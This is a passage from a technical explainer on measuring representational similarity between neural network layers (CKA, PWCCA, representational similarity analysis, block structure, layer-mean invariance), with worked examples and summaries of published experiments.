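where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other. The numerator adds up the squares of all these covariances, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Reordering the units doesn't change CKA, and neither does rotating the layer's axes. If each layer has a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two.

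For example, the activation patterns u = (1, 1, −1, −1), v = (1, −1, 1, −1) and w = (1, −1, −1, 1) over four inputs are uncorrelated. One layer has units with patterns u and v, and the other has units with patterns u and w. The only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 4, from the shared pattern u, so the numerator is 16. Each factor in the denominator is √(16 + 16), so the denominator is 32 and CKA is 0.5.

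An older family of measures uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of the units in each of the two layers so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the example, the correlations are 1 for the shared pattern and 0 for the rest, with a mean of 0.5. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the sums that account for more of a layer's activations.

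The measures differ in how much the size of a pattern matters:

| Change to the example | CKA | PWCCA | Mean CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared pattern ten times larger in both layers | 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| Unshared patterns ten times larger | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

CKA therefore mostly compares the largest patterns in the two layers.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced the layer-identification test in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They trained ten instances of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR10. For each layer of one instance, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in each of the others. This was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA and 1.4% with the mean CCA correlation. Choosing at random would be right about 10% of the time. On transformers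 with 12 sublayers, all the measures did better than chance, so the failure of the CCA measures depends on the architecture.

The instances were similar mainly in their largest patterns. In a layer of 64 units near the output, they shared only about ten directions, which is also the number of categories in CIFAR10.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, repeated the test with a measure of sensitivity. They chose a set of directions in which an image can change slightly, then measured how strongly a layer's activations respond to each direction and how much the responses to different directions overlap. On eight layers of ten small convolutional networks, this measure identified the corresponding layer 85.1% of the time with 768 random directions and 93.8% of the time with the 768 directions in which the images vary most. On the same networks, linear CKA reached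 94.4% and CCA reached 12.5%, which is chance for eight layers.

Adding up a layer's average squared responses over all the directions and dividing by the number of units gives the layer mean of a sensitivity measure. When Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani removed this total and kept only its distribution over directions, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 55.7% with random directions and from 93.8% to 78.1% with the images' own directions. So the total sensitivity helps to identify a layer across seeds. Some of this may come from the architecture alone, because a layer with more units has a larger total even if its units behave no differently.

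Layers can also pass the identification test without being very similar. Suppose layer 5 of one instance has a CKA of 0.42 with layer 5 of another and 0.40 with layers 4 and 6. The test counts this as a success because layer 5 is the closest match. A high success rate is therefore good evidence that the instances' layers come in the same order, but not that corresponding layers are very similar.

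### Counterparts and neighbours

A stricter test also compares a layer with the other layers of its own network. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) did this for a 12-layer version of BERT, a language model from Google, averaging the results over five pairs of models with different seeds. The seventh layers of two models were further apart, as measured by PWCCA, than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

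CKA gave a more favourable result, with layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Ding and colleagues also tried the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. By that measure, a layer was closer to its counterpart than to another layer of its own network only if that other layer was at least four or five layers away.

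Ding and colleagues count the PWCCA result against PWCCA because they expect models that differ only in seed to be similar. That expectation is reasonable, but it assumes much of the second premise. Their better evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from one layer's activations. Probe accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed, so the same layer makes about the same amount of useful information available in each model, at least for the tasks they tested.

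They also found that CKA can miss important differences. They removed a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those that vary least. In BERT's last layer, they had to remove 97% of the components before CKA showed a larger difference than it shows between networks trained from different seeds. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. PWCCA reached the same threshold after they removed about 55% of the components, when accuracy was still 75%. So two layers with a high CKA can still differ in many smaller patterns, some of which matter for the task.

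### How networks arrange individual images

Representational similarity analysis is a method from neuroscience for comparing systems whose parts don't correspond, such as a brain and an artificial network. It measures the distances between each system's responses to different inputs, then compares those distances across systems. Suppose a layer's activations for a cat and a dog are at a distance of 1, and both are at a distance of 4 from its activations for a truck. If another network has distances of 2, 8 and 8, the two sets of distances correlate perfectly. Both networks place the cat closer to the dog than to the truck, even if their individual units respond differently.

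Mehrer and colleagues used this method to compare their ten instances. With 1,000 test images, each layer has 499,500 distances, and ten instances make 45 pairs. For each pair, they computed the squared correlation between the two sets of distances, which is the share of variance the instances have in common. They repeated the experiment with ten instances each of two other architectures:

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Shared variance where agreement was lowest |
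|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | CIFAR10 | 84.4–85.9% | 44% |
| All-CNN-7 | CIFAR10 | 77.6–79.0% | 71% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 58.1% on average | 62% |

In all three, the instances agreed closely in the first layers and less in later ones. In AlexNet, however, shared variance rose back to 84% in the last layer before the output.

These results can be compatible with CKA's 99.3% success rate, even though Kornblith and colleagues based their convolutional network on All-CNN-C. The identification test only requires a layer to be more similar to its counterpart in another network than to that network's other layers. In Mehrer and colleagues' instances, the later layers resembled other layers of their own network more than they resembled the same layer in another instance. PWCCA, a different method, gave the same pattern for BERT, a different kind of network.

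The size of the disagreement depends on the distance measure. The 44% figure is for correlation distance, which leaves out how strongly the layer responds to an image overall. With Euclidean distance, the instances shared 74% of the variance in the same layer.

Mehrer and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to images within the same category. When they averaged the activations for each of the ten categories and compared the distances between these averages, the instances shared 88% of the variance in All-CNN-C's last layer. The instances agreed less when the images were grouped at random before averaging. So the instances largely agreed on which categories are close together, but not on how images within a category, such as individual cats, relate to each other. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that instances share about as many directions near the output as there are categories.

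A low score also doesn't prove that two layers have different jobs. All-CNN-C's last layer has ten channels for ten categories, so its job is presumably to score the categories in every instance. Yet the instances shared only 44% of the variance in distances between images. Training for accuracy rewards a network for separating cats from dogs, but does little to constrain how it arranges the cats. Klabunde and colleagues make the more general point that networks with similar outputs can have different internal activations.

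The instances agreed closely in the last layer after the first pass over the training data, but their agreement fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. Dropout with a probability of 0.6 reduced this divergence, raising the variance the instances shared from 44% to about 65%, so how much they diverge depends partly on the training method.

### The same pattern of layers with different contents

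Another approach is to compare the layers within each network first, and then check whether different seeds produce the same pattern. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) did this in *Logic Before Language* for 14-layer language models with 254 million parameters. They trained three seeds on 10 billion tokens each and computed the CKA between every pair of layers in the same model. For models with ordinary random starting weights, these values had an average correlation of 0.9955 between seeds and differed by 0.014 on average. Three other kinds of model also gave correlations above 0.99, but they are a weaker test because they inherited most of their weights from an earlier stage of training.

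The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't come from comparing layer 3 of one model with layer 3 of another. Layers 3 and 4 could have a CKA of 0.9 with each other in both models even if the models' third layers had nothing in common. Part of the correlation may also arise because neighbouring layers in most networks are more alike than distant ones.

Large image classifiers trained from different seeds can show the same pattern of similarity among their own layers even when those layers differ between networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, computed the CKA between all pairs of layers in ResNets of many widths and depths. Very wide or very deep networks contained what they call a block structure, a long run of consecutive layers with almost the same activations, apart from rotation and overall scale. It appeared in every seed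 they examined, although its size and position varied. When they compared different seeds, the layers inside the blocks were highly dissimilar, while layers outside the blocks had some similarity. In smaller networks without a block, the similarities between layers of two differently seeded networks were much the same as those between layers of a single network.

Blocks appear when a network is large relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on only part of CIFAR10, blocks appeared even in networks too narrow to develop one on the full dataset. The layers inside a block seem to add little. Probes for the image category hardly improved from one layer of the block to the next, and deleting layers from the middle of the network had little effect on accuracy. In such a network, layer 60 may not have a distinct job to compare across seeds.

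Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the differences between seeds to a small group of images that produce very large activations throughout the block. These images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture. Plain blue images strongly activated only the first network, and plain white images only the second.

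When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the strongest effect, the block disappeared in all three instances they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. The last row of the CKA example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. A few large patterns that the networks don't share can push the score close to zero, however similar the rest of the activations are. A low CKA between two such networks may therefore be a poor guide to how they process ordinary images.

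The blocks aren't necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues penalized layers in which a single direction accounted for more than 20% of the variance. This removed the block without lowering accuracy and made separately trained networks more alike. Varying the colours of the training images also reduced the block. Nguyen and colleagues note that they studied large networks trained on fairly small datasets, so their findings may not apply to language models trained on vast amounts of text. The findings may also not apply to the small convolutional networks in the thirty-instance experiment, since small networks usually had no block.

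### Equal amounts and similar arrangements

Layers can differ greatly on a similarity measure such as CKA and still have stable means. This is because such measures compare how two layers arrange the same inputs, while a layer mean measures the amount of one property, such as invariance to rotation.

Suppose 10% of the images have a blue background and another 10% have a white one. A layer in network A consists of one unit that returns 10 for blue backgrounds and 0 for everything else. The same layer in network B consists of one unit that does the same for white backgrounds. Turning a picture doesn't change the colour of its background, so both units are invariant to it and both layers have a mean Normalized Variance (NV) of 0. But the units respond to different images, so their correlation is −0.11 and the CKA between the layers is only 0.01.

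Conversely, two layers can have a high CKA but different NV. Suppose network C has a unit that returns 1 for one image and 5 for another, however the images are rotated. Network D has a unit that returns the same values for the upright images, but 3 and 7 when they are rotated by 90°. CKA on the upright images is 1, but NV is 0 in network C and 0.25 in network D. Including the rotated images only lowers CKA to 0.8.

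| Layers | Mean NV | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (blue and white backgrounds) | 0 and 0 | 0.01 |
| C and D (upright images only) | 0 and 0.25 | 1 |
| C and D (upright and rotated images) | 0 and 0.25 | 0.8 |

In larger layers, the two methods also give units different weights. The mean of NV counts every unit equally, while CKA depends mostly on the activity patterns with the most variance. If training on rotated images changed only the many units with small variances, the layer mean could change a lot while CKA between the old and new layers stayed near 1. Rotating a layer's axes doesn't change CKA, so it would be 1 for the earlier pair of layers whose mean NVs were 1 and 0.2.

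Mehrer and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the stable means that Quiroga and colleagues found. Two instances can arrange pictures of cats differently and still be equally invariant, as long as turning a picture moves its activations by about the same amount relative to the distances between pictures. Computing both NV and CKA on the same set of instances would test this directly, and would take little computation once the networks are trained.

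The second premise is therefore stronger than a comparison of layer means requires. Corresponding layers can differ in their activations, and even in the features they respond to, as long as a layer's place in the architecture largely determines how much of the measured property it has. For NV, the thirty-instance experiment is direct evidence of this in one small architecture.

Even this weaker premise can fail if a change happens at different depths in different instances. Suppose the means of four layers are 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 in one instance, and 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 in another. Both networks become invariant abruptly, but the second does so one layer later. The third layer's mean looks unstable, and averaging the instances gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, a gradual decline that neither network has. Other properties do shift in this way. The layer where massive activations first appear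 depends on the seed, as does the position of a block. Plotting a separate line for each instance makes such shifts visible. If they are common, a researcher could also record the layer at which each instance's mean first falls below a fixed value.

Layer means also have a practical advantage over similarity scores, because each mean describes one network rather than a pair. Comparing ten networks in pairs gives 45 similarity scores, but these are not independent, because each network contributes to nine of them.

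### Networks of different depth or design

When two networks have different numbers of layers, layer 5 of one may have no obvious counterpart in the other, so a researcher must align the layers before comparing their means. The simplest way is by relative depth, which places layer k of an L-layer network at k/L.

There is some evidence that layers correspond across networks. When Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare convolutional networks of different depths, the deeper network's additional layers seemed to fit between those of the shallower one. Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep ResNets of similar accuracy and found that, in networks without a block structure, corresponding layers were at roughly the same relative depth. Layers inside a block structure had no good counterpart in other architectures.

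Relative depths rarely match exactly, but a layer mean is a single number, so it can be interpolated between layers. Layer 3 of an 8-layer network is at a relative depth of 0.375, halfway between layers 4 and 5 of a 12-layer network. If those two layers have means of 0.5 and 0.4, layer 3's mean is compared with 0.45.

Relative depth can be misleading if the deeper network's extra layers are not spread evenly. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two standard image classifiers, each have four stages of residual blocks (short groups of layers, unrelated to the block structure above). They differ only in the third stage, which has 6 blocks in ResNet-50 and 23 in ResNet-101. The second stage ends after block 7 in both, which is a relative depth of 7/16 in ResNet-50 but 7/33 in ResNet-101. Aligning the whole networks by relative depth would therefore pair the end of ResNet-50's second stage with a point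 between blocks 14 and 15 of ResNet-101, well inside its third stage. It is better to align the stages first and use relative depth only within each stage. Kornblith and colleagues found support for this in a smaller ResNet, where layers in the same stage were more alike than layers in different stages.

The type of layer matters too. In the same ResNet, activations just after a residual addition resembled those after other additions, but activations inside the residual blocks did not resemble one another in this way. Pairing a layer after an addition in one network with a layer inside a block in another could produce a difference in means unrelated to the intended difference between the networks.

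Extra layers may also add little. Kornblith and colleagues built deeper versions of a convolutional network by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but repeating the layers eight times made it worse. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, and probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through. The middle of that network therefore corresponds to a point near the end of a shallower one, so matching layers by relative depth would pair the wrong ones.

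In such cases, a researcher can instead align the layers by CKA, pairing each layer with its most similar counterpart while keeping the layers in order. Of the measures Kornblith and colleagues tried, only CKA could find counterparts across architectures. The alignment should not use the measure under study. If one design becomes invariant to rotation later than another, aligning their layers by mean NV would hide that difference.

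When two networks have very different designs, there may be no sensible way to pair all their layers. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani studied both ResNets and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They chose a suitable series of layers for each design without requiring the two series to correspond one to one. Both designs have a final layer before the output, which is a natural place to compare layer means.

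Even there, the comparison has to use the same kind of average for both networks. If one layer consists of ReLU channels and the other is a residual stream, the trace measure described earlier is the safest choice, provided there are enough images to compute it, because neither rescaling nor rotation affects it.
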